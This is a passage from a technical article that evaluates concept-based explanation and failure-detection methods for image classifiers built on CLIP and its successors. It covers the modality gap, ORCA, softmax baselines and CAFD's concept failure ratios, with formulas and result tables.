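CHILI is also hard to use for debugging another classifier. It needs outlines of concepts, and a major attraction of CLIP was that nobody had to draw them. It also works by reweighting the contributions of CLIP's own patches and heads, which can't be done for a ResNet18 embedding passed through the map because that embedding is a single vector without those parts.

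### The gap between images and text

Another weakness of CLIP's scores comes from the geometry of the shared space. Images and texts form two separate clusters, even though training is supposed to bring matching pairs together. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that the distance between the clusters stayed at roughly 0.34 to 0.35 across four models trained with CLIP's objective and embeddings of 64 to 512 dimensions. Training itself can create this gap. In an experiment in *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), the clusters started in the same place, but after training, a linear classifier could separate all the image embeddings from the text embeddings.

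Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, work out what this does to a similarity score. Let μ_T be the average text embedding and μ_I the average image embedding. Write a concept's text embedding as μ_T + c and a picture's embedding as μ_I + p, so that c and p are what distinguish this concept and this picture from the average. Their dot product is then

(μ_T + c)·(μ_I + p) = c·p + c·μ_I + μ_T·p + μ_T·μ_I

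Only c·p measures whether the picture matches the concept. The other three terms come from the positions of the clusters. Which of them matter depends on what one compares:

| Term | Two concepts on one picture | One concept on many pictures |
|---|---|---|
| c·p (the match) | remains | remains |
| c·μ_I | remains | cancels |
| μ_T·p | cancels | remains |
| μ_T·μ_I | cancels | cancels |

Centring means subtracting the average embeddings before comparing. Subtracting μ_T from the text embeddings removes μ_T·p, which helps when ranking pictures by one concept. Subtracting μ_I from the image embeddings removes c·μ_I, which helps when comparing two concepts on one picture, as the heatmaps do. Both statements are slightly simplified because they ignore the rescaling of vectors to length one. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* centres both images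 and concepts, which removes all three unwanted terms.

The heatmaps of Hu and colleagues use no centring, so they still contain c·μ_I. The map doesn't remove this term either, because it sends the average classifier embedding to μ_I. This could partly explain why tail > beak usually holds for trucks.

### Does centring work in practice?

The algebra is convincing, but the measurements are mixed. Tokas and colleagues use a VLM to find a concept in images, then hide it to see how a classifier's output changes. For a ResNet18 classifier, they compared this method's ranking of concepts with a ranking based on annotated or separately generated outlines. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings before and after subtracting the average text embedding, for faces (CelebA) and everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff).

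| VLM | Faces, before → after | Scenes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.409 → 0.371 | 0.272 → 0.331 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 0.186 → 0.349 | 0.156 → 0.197 |
| SigLIP | 0.525 → 0.526 | 0.274 → 0.300 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.544 → 0.573 | 0.192 → 0.245 |

Centring helped in most cases, but it hurt CLIP on faces. When Tokas and colleagues also adjusted the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other, centring raised the correlation in four of the eight cases and lowered it in the other four.

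Closing the gap can also make the results worse. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved the image and text clusters towards each other in small steps and measured zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets. At the best setting, 3,487 wrong predictions became right and 1,556 right ones became wrong. At the worst, 5,238 became right and 33,804 became wrong, with five classes in each dataset absorbing an average of 67.2% of these new errors.

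The reason is that the shift doesn't affect all classes equally. If g = μ_I − μ_T is the gap, moving each cluster towards the other by a fraction α of g changes the score of a class with text embedding t by −α g·t, plus terms that are the same for every class. Some classes gain more than others, so CLIP starts to assign them images that belong to other classes. When the clusters meet, their shared centre is halfway between the old ones but isn't zero, so the unwanted preference for certain texts changes but doesn't disappear.

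Subtracting each cluster's own average avoids this problem, but Sato and colleagues found that the subtraction affected accuracy differently across datasets.

One likely reason is that the clusters differ in more than their averages. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied six models, including CLIP and its successors SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. Some directions were active only for images or only for text, and removing them closed the gap without harming performance. Removing these directions looks more promising than centring, but nobody seems to have tried it on strength predicates.

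### Are comparisons safer than single scores?

The heatmaps don't rely on a single score as proof that a concept is present. They compare the scores of two concepts on one picture, then average over many pictures. One could also compare the scores of one concept across pictures. Each kind of comparison cancels two of the three unwanted terms (see the table of terms), so comparing scores is a good answer to the problem of the gap.

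Comparing one concept across pictures and averaging over groups is a weak answer to concept hallucination. Kazmierczak and colleagues did both and still found failure rates of 40–50%. The comparison works well between classes but is close to chance within a class.

No equally direct test exists for comparing two concepts on one picture. This comparison should cancel one of the confounds, because a close-up that raises the scores of all concepts equally doesn't change their order. But it can't cancel an association between a concept and the class. If a truck's wheels are out of frame, CLIP will probably still score wheels above ears, because the picture still shows a truck. On ImageNet, the presence of a part raised its score by 0.17 points on average, so it would change the order only if the two concepts were already almost tied.

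The results of Mangal and colleagues don't settle how reliable CLIP is. Most of the comparisons they expected to hold did so for CLIP's own embeddings (with exceptions such as those involving "text"), but each one compares a concept typical of the class with one that isn't, so a model that recognised only the class would also satisfy them.

A better test would use RIVAL10's attribute labels to split the trucks into those with and without visible wheels, then compare how often wheels > ears holds in each group. If it holds about equally often in both, the predicate describes trucks in general rather than the individual image. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to read a heatmap as showing which classes an embedding resembles, expressed in terms of their parts.

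### Pictures in poor light

CLIP can also fail on the whole picture. Hu and colleagues report that their CLIP's robust accuracy is only 14.8% under changes in brightness, compared with 98.79% accuracy on ordinary RIVAL10 pictures. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. They don't report how large the changes were, or whether a picture counted as wrong if CLIP misclassified it at just one of several brightness levels. So 14.8% may be a worst case, and CLIP may do much better in ordinary dim light.

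If the figure does apply, CLIP is nearly useless as a reference for such pictures. Of 1,000 dark photographs, CLIP would label 148 correctly. If a classifier labelled 800 correctly, the encoder-or-head test could use only those of its 200 failures that CLIP gets right, or about 30 if the two models' errors were unrelated. A run-time detector that flagged every disagreement with CLIP would reject at least 652 of the classifier's 800 correct predictions.

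However, the encoder-or-head test depends less on CLIP's image encoder than it seems to. The test keeps only pictures that CLIP labels correctly, so comparing the mapped embedding's label with CLIP's is the same as comparing it with the true label. An engineer who has the true labels could therefore run the comparison without CLIP's labels for the dark pictures. Darkening the pictures does not affect the captions.

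The main worry is then the map, which is fitted on ordinary photographs and may translate the embeddings of dark ones badly. A simple fix for artificially darkened photographs is to fit the map from the classifier's embedding of the dark copy to CLIP's embedding of the original. This wouldn't work for photographs taken at night, because they have no bright original.

### Newer models

CLIP's successors are considerably more accurate. SigLIP, for example, is trained to judge separately whether each image-text pair matches, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the right caption from a batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds several further objectives, including writing captions and predicting where in the picture a described object is. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at unusual angles and in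 unusual places.

| Model | Image encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 68.3% | 55.3% |
| SigLIP | ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 76.2% | 70.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| CLIP | ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-g/16, 384 pixels | 85.0% | 88.0% |

The first row shows the type of encoder that Hu and colleagues used. At the same size, SigLIP 2 scores 9.9 points higher on ImageNet and 18.3 points higher on ObjectNet. The larger gain on ObjectNet suggests that SigLIP 2 relies less on typical surroundings, although the two datasets differ in other ways too.

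Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025), another successor to CLIP, averages 86.6 on zero-shot robustness tests based on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 was still competitive in late 2026. Its variants took the top nine places in a ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 would take little work, since it would only require fitting a new map and embedding the captions again. Hu and colleagues warn, however, that the two embedding spaces should have similar dimensions. With SigLIP 2, the encoder-or-head test would have to drop fewer failures on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

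Better class labels don't guarantee better concept scores, though. Tokas and colleagues found that SigLIP's best setting clearly beat CLIP's on faces, with a correlation of 0.615 against 0.409, but CLIP was slightly ahead on everyday scenes, with 0.331 against 0.318. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested only CLIP, so it isn't known how often SigLIP 2 would fail their test.

### Models that name what is in a region

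A different approach is to show a multimodal language model part of a picture and ask what is there. Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, using four open models with no additional training. They cropped the picture around an annotated box, enlarged the crop to 512 × 512 pixels and asked for a one-word label.

For PASCAL-Part, which has 20 kinds of objects and 89 kinds of parts, the model had to choose from a list. ADE20K has about 3,000 labels, too many for the prompt, so the model answered freely. A text encoder then matched the answer to the most similar label, or to "unknown" if none was close enough. The table gives the share of exactly correct labels.

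| Model | PASCAL-Part objects | PASCAL-Part parts | ADE20K objects | ADE20K parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (7B) | 62.2% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 79.2% | 37.7% | 14.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 81.0% | 41.5% | 19.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 88.6% | 51.1% | 26.6% | 43.7% |

The best model names objects well when the list is short, but gets only about half of the parts right. This matters for the heatmaps because most of their concepts for trucks and animals are parts or surface properties. Resolution explains some of the difficulty, since enlarging the crops raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on parts from 44.2% to 51.0% in a trial on 500 pictures. The figures for ADE20K are low partly because the scoring counts a reasonable synonym as wrong if the text encoder matches it to another label. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and have at most 32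 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do much better.

The study doesn't show whether these models avoid concept hallucination, because every box contained a real object or part and the models only had to identify which one. Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues report hallucination rates, just 2.2% for parts with Qwen2.5-VL, but they use the word for answers that aren't on the list or break the required format. A model that is shown a truck's bumper and answers "wheel" makes an ordinary error by this definition. Repeating the test of Kazmierczak and colleagues would require asking about wheels in pictures that have none.

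These models also can't directly replace CLIP in the map, because in this set-up they return words rather than an embedding that can be compared with ResNet18's. They could instead check an explanation afterwards. If a heatmap suggests that a classifier has trouble with wheels, a multimodal model could go through thousands of the classifier's failures and record whether wheels are visible in each. A person could check the eight trucks that Hu and colleagues attribute to encoder errors more quickly by eye.

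## Detecting errors by ranking thousands of concepts

The heatmap detector describes every picture with the same 18 concepts, but ORCA (Ordinal Ranking of Concept Activation) gives each class its own list. It treats a prediction as reliable if the concepts of the predicted class fit the picture better than those of the other classes. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) tests ORCA on CLIP, which is both the classifier and the source of the concept scores, so ORCA needs no map.

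### Counting the top concepts

With C classes and K concepts per class, the full list has C × K entries. ORCA computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each concept, multiplies it by 100, and keeps the K concepts with the highest scores. If CLIP clearly recognises a truck, these should be the K truck concepts. A mixture of concepts from several classes suggests that the prediction may be wrong.

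Let T be the set of the K highest-scoring concepts and A_c the concepts of class c. The counting version, ORCA-B, predicts the class ĉ with the most concepts in T, and its confidence is

|T ∩ A_ĉ| / K

The rank-weighted version, ORCA-R, gives more weight to concepts near the top. The concept at rank i has the weight

w_i = log(K + 2 − i) / Σ_j log(K + 2 − j)

where the sum runs over all K ranks, so the weights add up to 1. Each class receives the weights of the ranks that its concepts occupy. ORCA-R predicts the class with the largest total, and that total is its confidence.

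Here is an invented example with K = 4, for a photograph of a ship beside a road:

| Truck | Ship | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| cargo area: 27 | hull: 28 | wings: 20 |
| four wheels: 26 | deck: 25 | tail fin: 18 |
| cab: 20 | mast: 22 | cockpit: 17 |
| headlights: 19 | anchor: 21 | jet engine: 17 |
| **average: 23** | **average: 24** | **average: 18** |

The top four concepts are hull, cargo area, four wheels and deck. Two belong to ship and two to truck, so ORCA-B has a tie, with a confidence of 0.5. ORCA-R weights the four concepts 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14, in that order. Ship gets 0.34 + 0.14 = 0.48 and truck gets 0.29 + 0.23 = 0.52, so ORCA-R wrongly predicts "truck", but with low confidence. Both versions would have a confidence of 1 for a picture whose top four were all truck concepts.

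An older method by Menon and Vondrick averages the scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest average, which is "ship" in this example. Comparing ORCA with this method shows how much ranking concepts adds beyond simply using them.

### The standard confidence score

Most classifiers already produce a confidence score. The softmax function turns the class scores s_c into positive numbers that add up to 1:

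p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For the averages above it is 0.73.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for detecting errors. MSP is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. For example, the paper's CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 80% on the images it misclassified. But correct predictions usually had a higher MSP, and a detector relies only on this difference.

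Two measures of a detector are common:

- AUROC is here the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. The CIFAR-10 network reached 93%.
- The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) uses a single threshold. "Positive" here means a correct prediction. One sets the threshold so that 95% of correct predictions pass, and FPR95 is the share of failures that also pass. The false alarm rate is then 5%, and the detection rate is 100% minus FPR95.

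MSP is surprisingly hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores from several research fields on many kinds of failure, and MSP did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat it across medical datasets. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls it the canonical baseline.

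There is a theoretical reason for this. Suppose that MSP really equals p, the probability that the prediction for a picture is right. By Bayes' rule, the picture is more likely to come from the correct predictions than from the failures by a factor of

p / (1 − p) × (share of failures / share of correct predictions)

The second factor is the same for every picture, so this ratio rises with p. Ranking by MSP is then the same as ranking by the ratio, which is the best possible ranking according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) makes this argument, but notes that modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated: their MSP doesn't match their accuracy. The ranking can therefore be improved, though perhaps not by much without new information.

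### ORCA's results

Nguyen and colleagues used two versions of CLIP. The table shows AUROC and FPR95, in percent, for the version with the ViT-B/32 image encoder. "Class names" is ordinary zero-shot classification with MSP, and "averaged concepts" is the older method with MSP.

| Dataset | K | Class names | Averaged concepts | ORCA-B | ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.92 / 58.66 | 89.28 / 58.77 | 87.34 / 50.52 | 89.00 / 52.70 |
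| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 81.15 / 71.09 | 82.54 / 67.38 | 83.35 / 67.35 | 83.40 / 67.00 |
| ImageNet | 25 | 79.44 / 72.91 | 80.77 / 71.34 | 80.77 / 69.19 | 80.91 / 71.70 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 76.42 / 80.24 | 73.93 / 77.54 | 76.20 / 77.80 | 77.55 / 71.29 |
| RESISC45 | 10 | 77.92 / 80.35 | 77.47 / 82.25 | 77.71 / 86.31 | 78.24 / 76.52 |

On ImageNet, ORCA-B has the same AUROC as averaged concepts but a lower FPR95. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it catches 30.8% of failures, compared with 28.7% for averaged concepts and 27.1% for class names.

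On CIFAR-10, ORCA-B has the worst AUROC of the four methods but the best FPR95. This is possible because AUROC covers all thresholds, while FPR95 covers only one. ORCA-B may pick out the most doubtful predictions well but have trouble ranking the rest, since all images whose top ten concepts belong to one class tie at a confidence of 1. With CLIP's other image encoder, a ResNet-101, ORCA-B was worse than class names on both AUROC (84.90 against 85.98) and FPR95 (66.09 against 62.98).

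EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain satellite and aerial pictures of land use and other scenes. With ResNet-101, averaged concepts have a slightly lower FPR95 than ORCA-R on both datasets, although Nguyen and colleagues write that ORCA-R beats all baselines on every measure. The best evidence for ranking is the EuroSAT result with ViT-B/32, where ORCA-R has an FPR95 6.25 points below that of averaged concepts and a higher AUROC. This still wouldn't make CLIP usable for the task. ORCA-R labels half of the pictures correctly, and discarding those it flags at the FPR95 threshold raises its accuracy on the rest to only 57%.

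### Ranking or simply having concepts?

The 3.72-point fall in FPR95 on ImageNet consists of 1.57 points from averaged concepts and another 2.15 from counting. This makes ranking look like the larger part. But the concepts also raise accuracy, from 58.37% to 63.20%, so there are fewer failures to catch. Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, these methods label the following numbers wrongly and fail to flag them:

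- class names: about 15,180
- averaged concepts: about 13,130
- ORCA-B: about 12,790

By this count, averaged concepts provide 86% of the improvement.

ORCA-R has a slightly worse FPR95 on ImageNet than averaged concepts, which is also strange because ORCA-R uses more information about the ranking. On the satellite datasets, ORCA-R is clearly the better version and ORCA-B is sometimes much worse than the baseline. An engineer with a new dataset wouldn't know which to choose.

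The difference could partly come from how FPR95 is computed. ORCA-B has at most K confidence levels, 25 on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR-10, so there may be no threshold that passes exactly 95% of correct predictions. If the scores of correct predictions and failures follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 81%, passing 94.4% of correct predictions instead of 95% already lowers the FPR by about 2 points, which is ORCA-B's whole advantage over averaged concepts. Rounding in the other direction would make ORCA-B look worse than it is. ORCA-R has far more levels and also does well on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/32, so rounding probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

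Each method also detects a different set of errors, because ORCA changes the predicted labels as well as the confidence, as the ship example shows. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that makes the classifier less accurate can raise its AUROC if the added errors are easy to detect. A cleaner comparison would be to keep the labels from the class names and use ORCA's count only as their confidence score.

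### A stronger baseline

The baseline in these experiments may be unusually weak. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) also measured MSP for CLIP with ViT-B/32, under the name Maximum Concept Matching. It reports a zero-shot accuracy of 62.0% on ImageNet, well above the 58.37% reported by Nguyen and colleagues, perhaps because the captions differed. The table compares the FPR95 of both baselines with that of whichever version of ORCA did better.

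| Dataset | Class names, Nguyen and colleagues | Class names, Lafon and colleagues | Better version of ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.66 | 52.1 | 50.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.09 | 67.3 | 67.00 |
| ImageNet | 72.91 | 71.3 | 69.19 |
| EuroSAT | 80.24 | 87.6 | 71.29 |

Most of ORCA's advantage disappears on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and over 40% of it disappears on ImageNet. Averaged concepts have no advantage left on ImageNet, since Lafon and colleagues reach an AUROC of 80.8 and an FPR95 of 71.3 without any concepts. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same values, 80.71 and 71.38. Comparisons across papers are a bit risky because test splits and captions can differ, but two independent measurements that agree this closely are fairly convincing. ORCA keeps its advantage on EuroSAT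 because CLIP does even worse there in the other two papers.

The meaning of the concepts may also not matter. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) took descriptions such as "a waffle, which has a round shape" and replaced everything after the class name with random words or characters. On ImageNet, CLIP with ViT-B/32 scored 63.31% with the random text, 63.12% with the real descriptions and 62.01% with a plain caption. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over several texts.

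This experiment measured accuracy, not error detection. It applies directly to ORCA only if ORCA's texts also contain the class name, which its formulas don't specify. A good control would run ORCA with the class name plus K random phrases for each class. If FPR95 stayed the same, the concepts would contribute little to the result.

### 25,000 concepts

The concept list grows with the number of classes. It has 100 entries for CIFAR-10, 2,000 for CIFAR-100 and up to 25,000 for ImageNet. (Some concepts may appear under several classes.) With 512 numbers per embedding, storing 25,000 embeddings takes 12.8 million numbers, more than ResNet18 has parameters. Calculating the similarities still takes little compute compared with running CLIP's image encoder, and the main difficulty is getting 25,000 good concepts.

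For CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, Nguyen and colleagues used several prompts to ask GPT-3.5 for distinctive visual concepts, then chose the ten best for each class by hand. These two datasets also had the largest improvements in FPR95 over class names, 8 to 9 points, and the hand-picked list may account for some of this. The list alone doesn't explain ORCA-R's advantage over averaged concepts if both used the same one, but ranking might benefit more from a list in which a person has avoided overlap between classes.

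For ImageNet, which has too many classes for this, Nguyen and colleagues started from an existing collection with up to 500 candidates per class and kept those with the highest average similarity to pictures of the class. This has two drawbacks:

- It requires labelled pictures.
- It doesn't check that a concept is visible or distinctive. Because of concept hallucination, parts that are usually out of view could easily pass.

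Large sets of classes also undermine ORCA's basic assumption. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, and many of them share pointed ears, thick fur and a bushy tail. The 25 top-ranked concepts for a correctly labelled husky could be full of concepts from other breeds, and ORCA-B would then give the label low confidence. Drawing the vocabulary from a knowledge base is meant to avoid writing a separate list for each class.

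The concepts are also supposed to explain the failures. In one of two examples, CLIP mistakes a ship near a road for an automobile, and "four wheels" and "road vehicle" score highly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the road caused the error, which is plausible, but as with the heatmaps, the scores alone can't show this.

### Detectors that use labelled pictures

If labelled pictures are available, they can be used in better ways than selecting concepts. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its detector, TrustVLM, directly with ORCA-R. TrustVLM averages the embeddings of 16 labelled pictures per class. It then measures how similar a new picture is to the average for its predicted class, and adds that similarity to the MSP.

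Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, with ViT-B/32, FPR95 was 70.00 for MSP, 63.66 for ORCA-R and 48.95 for TrustVLM. On EuroSAT alone, TrustVLM's FPR95 was less than 2 points lower than ORCA-R's. The best version of TrustVLM also uses a second image encoder, DINOv2, which accounts for part of its advantage. On a set of ten image-classification benchmarks that includes EuroSAT, with the ViT-B/16 encoder, mean FPR95 was 70.10 for MSP, 63.20 for TrustVLM with CLIP's own image encoder and 54.47 for TrustVLM with DINOv2.

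Two other detectors do much better than ORCA on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues compress CLIP's image embeddings to 128 numbers and fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training pictures of each class. They treat a prediction as suspicious if the new picture is unusual for the predicted class. Lafon and colleagues' detector, ViLU, is a small network trained to predict CLIP's errors from the picture's embedding, the text embedding of the predicted class and a weighted mixture of all the class embeddings. The table shows results with ViT-B/32.

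| Detector | Use of labelled pictures | AUROC | FPR95 | Failures caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, Lafon and colleagues | none | 80.8 | 71.3 | 28.7% |
| ORCA-B | selecting concepts | 80.77 | 69.19 | 30.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | fitting a distribution per class | 87.52 | 55.26 | 44.7% |
| ViLU | training on CLIP's errors | 89.5 | 47.4 | 52.6% |

Neither of the last two methods uses concepts. An engineer who only wants to catch errors has little reason to choose ORCA over them if labelled images of the right kind exist.

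That condition is important. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs, Lin and colleagues' detector did worse than MSP, with an AUROC of 68.83 against 76.14 (using ViT-B/16). When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on captioned pictures from the web and tested it on 12 other datasets, its mean FPR95 was slightly better than MSP's (68.6 against 70.5), but on photographs of car models it was more than 10 points worse than MSP.

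## Extending the concept vocabulary to ImageNet

ORCA's list of concepts grows in proportion to the number of classes. A heatmap compares every pair of concepts, so its size grows with the square of the number of concepts. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) argues that this makes heatmaps too large to be practical for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes need far more concepts than the 18 used for RIVAL10. *CAFD* instead gives each concept a single number, so it can use tens of thousands of concepts.

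### How large the heatmaps would be

The run-time detector of Hu and colleagues needs two heatmaps per class, which is 2Cn² cells for n concepts and C classes. Each cell needs only one bit because the heatmaps are binarised.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Cells | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | 10 | 18 | 6,480 | 810 bytes |
| ImageNet, a modest list | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁹ | 250 MB |
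| ImageNet, ORCA's list | 1,000 | 25,000 | 1.25 × 10¹² | 156 GB |
| ImageNet, CAFD's vocabulary | 1,000 | 72,582 | 1.05 × 10¹³ | 1.3 TB |

With 1,000 concepts, the size is still manageable. For comparison, ResNet101, the ImageNet classifier in the CAFD experiments, has about 45 million parameters, which take up 180 MB at 32 bits each. Checking a picture also requires only the two heatmaps for its predicted class, which together take up 250 KB.

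With 25,000 concepts or more, the objection is correct for heatmaps that compare all pairs. But comparisons between irrelevant concepts, such as whether a truck is closer to "beak" than to "saxophone", are unnecessary. The heatmaps for each class could cover just 50 concepts, 25 that fit the class and 25 that fit the classes it is most often confused with. The 2,000 heatmaps would then have 5 million cells in total and take up 625 KB.

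### Too few failures and too many judgements

A harder problem is getting enough failures to compare the pairs of concepts. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so a classifier with 77% accuracy, which is typical of a ResNet101, mislabels 11 or 12 per class on average. Hu and colleagues had about as many failures per class on RIVAL10, which was already too few even though they had only 153 pairs to compare, whereas a list of 1,000 concepts has 499,500.

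If just a fifth of the pairs are evenly matched and 39% of those appear decisive only by chance, as on RIVAL10, each incorrect heatmap would contain about 39,000 meaningless 1s. Reducing the standard error of an evenly matched comparison to 0.05 would require 100 failures per class. Finding that many at 77% accuracy would mean labelling about 435 new pictures per class, or 435,000 in total, which would cost far more than 250 MB of storage.

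Debugging also requires someone to decide which concepts matter for each class. RIVAL10 required 180 such judgements (18 concepts for each of ten classes), which came from its attribute labels. A list of 1,000 concepts for 1,000 classes would require a million. The run-time detector doesn't need these judgements because it uses every cell, but without them an engineer can't tell which differences in a heatmap are surprising.

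Hu and colleagues suggest that VLMs could supply the concepts in future, and language models can already do much of this work. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), GPT-4o mini writes 25 visual concepts for each ImageNet class, each two or three words long and without the class name. Filters based on wording and on CLIP then remove unsuitable ones. This makes it easy to list concepts that fit a class, but a concept missing from the list may still fit. If "pointed ears" appears in the list for huskies but not in the one for malamutes, treating it as irrelevant to malamutes would create a false rule.

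The encoder-or-head test avoids all of this because it needs only the 1,000 class names. On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy and the quality of the map limit the test. The CLIP model that Hu and colleagues used labels about 68% of ImageNet correctly, and it probably does worse on the pictures that another classifier gets wrong, so the test would have to drop at least a third of the failures. The map would also have to preserve the differences between similar classes, such as huskies and malamutes. Moayeri and colleagues fitted their maps on ImageNet, so the parts of the test already exist. Before trusting the diagnoses, an engineer should measure how often the mapped embeddings get the right label on pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

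### A vocabulary from Visual Genome

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues avoid writing concepts by hand. They take them from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures in which people have annotated objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. It has more than 100,000 categories of objects and 40,000 of attributes. The procedure comes from their earlier paper, *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*:

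1. Compute a concept vector for each Visual Genome concept.
2. Embed every training image of the classifier with CLIP and find the ten most similar concepts.
3. Pool these concepts over all training images and remove duplicates.

New pictures then get their ten concepts from this pool, with the map in place of CLIP's image encoder.

The earlier paper gives the size of the pool for three datasets and the number of concepts the test images would add if all of Visual Genome were available. The fourth column below is ten times the number of training images divided by the size of the vocabulary.

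| Dataset | Training images | Vocabulary | Average images per concept | Test concepts missing from the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 18,510 | 27 | 1,199 (13%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 33,366 | 15 | 1,573 (9%) |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 72,582 | 177 | 138 (1%) |

Ten classes of 32 × 32 pixel images yielded 18,510 concepts, which is suspicious because people could not see most of them at that resolution. The procedure has no minimum similarity, so every image gets ten concepts even if only three fit. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose ten after looking at a sample of images and judging that any further concepts were mostly noise. CLIP's concept hallucination probably adds more errors.

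Storing the ImageNet vocabulary takes 72,582 × 512 ≈ 37 million numbers, or about 150 MB at 32 bits. This is only somewhat less than the 250 MB for heatmaps of 1,000 concepts, but unlike heatmap storage, it grows only linearly, so 72 times as many concepts fit into less space.

### The Concept Failure Ratio

For each concept in the vocabulary, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compute a Concept Failure Ratio:

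CFR(concept) = misclassified training images with the concept / all training images with the concept

An image counts as having a concept if the concept is among the ten most similar to it. A new image is then described by the ratios of its ten concepts.

Here is an invented example with four concepts per picture instead of ten. The classifier mislabels 2% of its training images overall.

| Concept | Training images with it | Misclassified | CFR | CFR after smoothing |
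|---|---|---|---|---|
| pickup truck | 4,000 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| snow | 500 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| fog | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| tarpaulin | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

A new photograph whose closest concepts are these four, in this order, gets the vector (0.01, 0.12, 0.25, 0.50). The high ratios for snow and fog are useful warnings. The ratio for "tarpaulin" is the highest, but it is based on a single failure.

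The last column shows a simple remedy, which is not part of CAFD. It adds 50 imaginary images to each concept, one of them misclassified, to match the overall failure rate. The values for common concepts barely change, while the value for "tarpaulin" falls from 0.50 to 0.04. This correction could matter a lot on CIFAR-100, where concepts average only 15 images each and the rarer half presumably have far fewer.

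The ratio also ignores the class. If snow causes errors only for trucks, pictures of huskies in snow still get the same warning. The ratio may also partly measure how difficult each class is. If a classifier often mislabels cats, "whiskers", "kitten" and "fur" will all have high ratios, even if they have nothing to do with the errors.

### The other features of CAFD

CAFD stands for Concept-Aware Fault Detection. Despite the name, most of its features have nothing to do with concepts. For each picture, it combines the ten ratios with:

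- the classifier's predicted class, its scores for all classes (the logits) and the probabilities that softmax computes from them
- DeepGini, a measure of uncertainty
- a score for how well the most similar training images support the prediction.

DeepGini is 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is the probability of class c. A higher value means more uncertainty. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.50.

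The neighbour score uses the K training images whose embeddings are closest to that of the new picture. If d_i is the distance to neighbour i, y_i its true label and ŷ the predicted label, the score is

Σ exp(−d_i²/τ) · [y_i = ŷ] / Σ exp(−d_i²/τ)

The bracket is 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise, and τ controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. Suppose three neighbours have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the closest has the predicted label. The score is then 0.8/2.0 = 0.4, which is a fairly bad sign for the prediction.

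Logistic regression turns the features x into a probability of failure:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β·x)))

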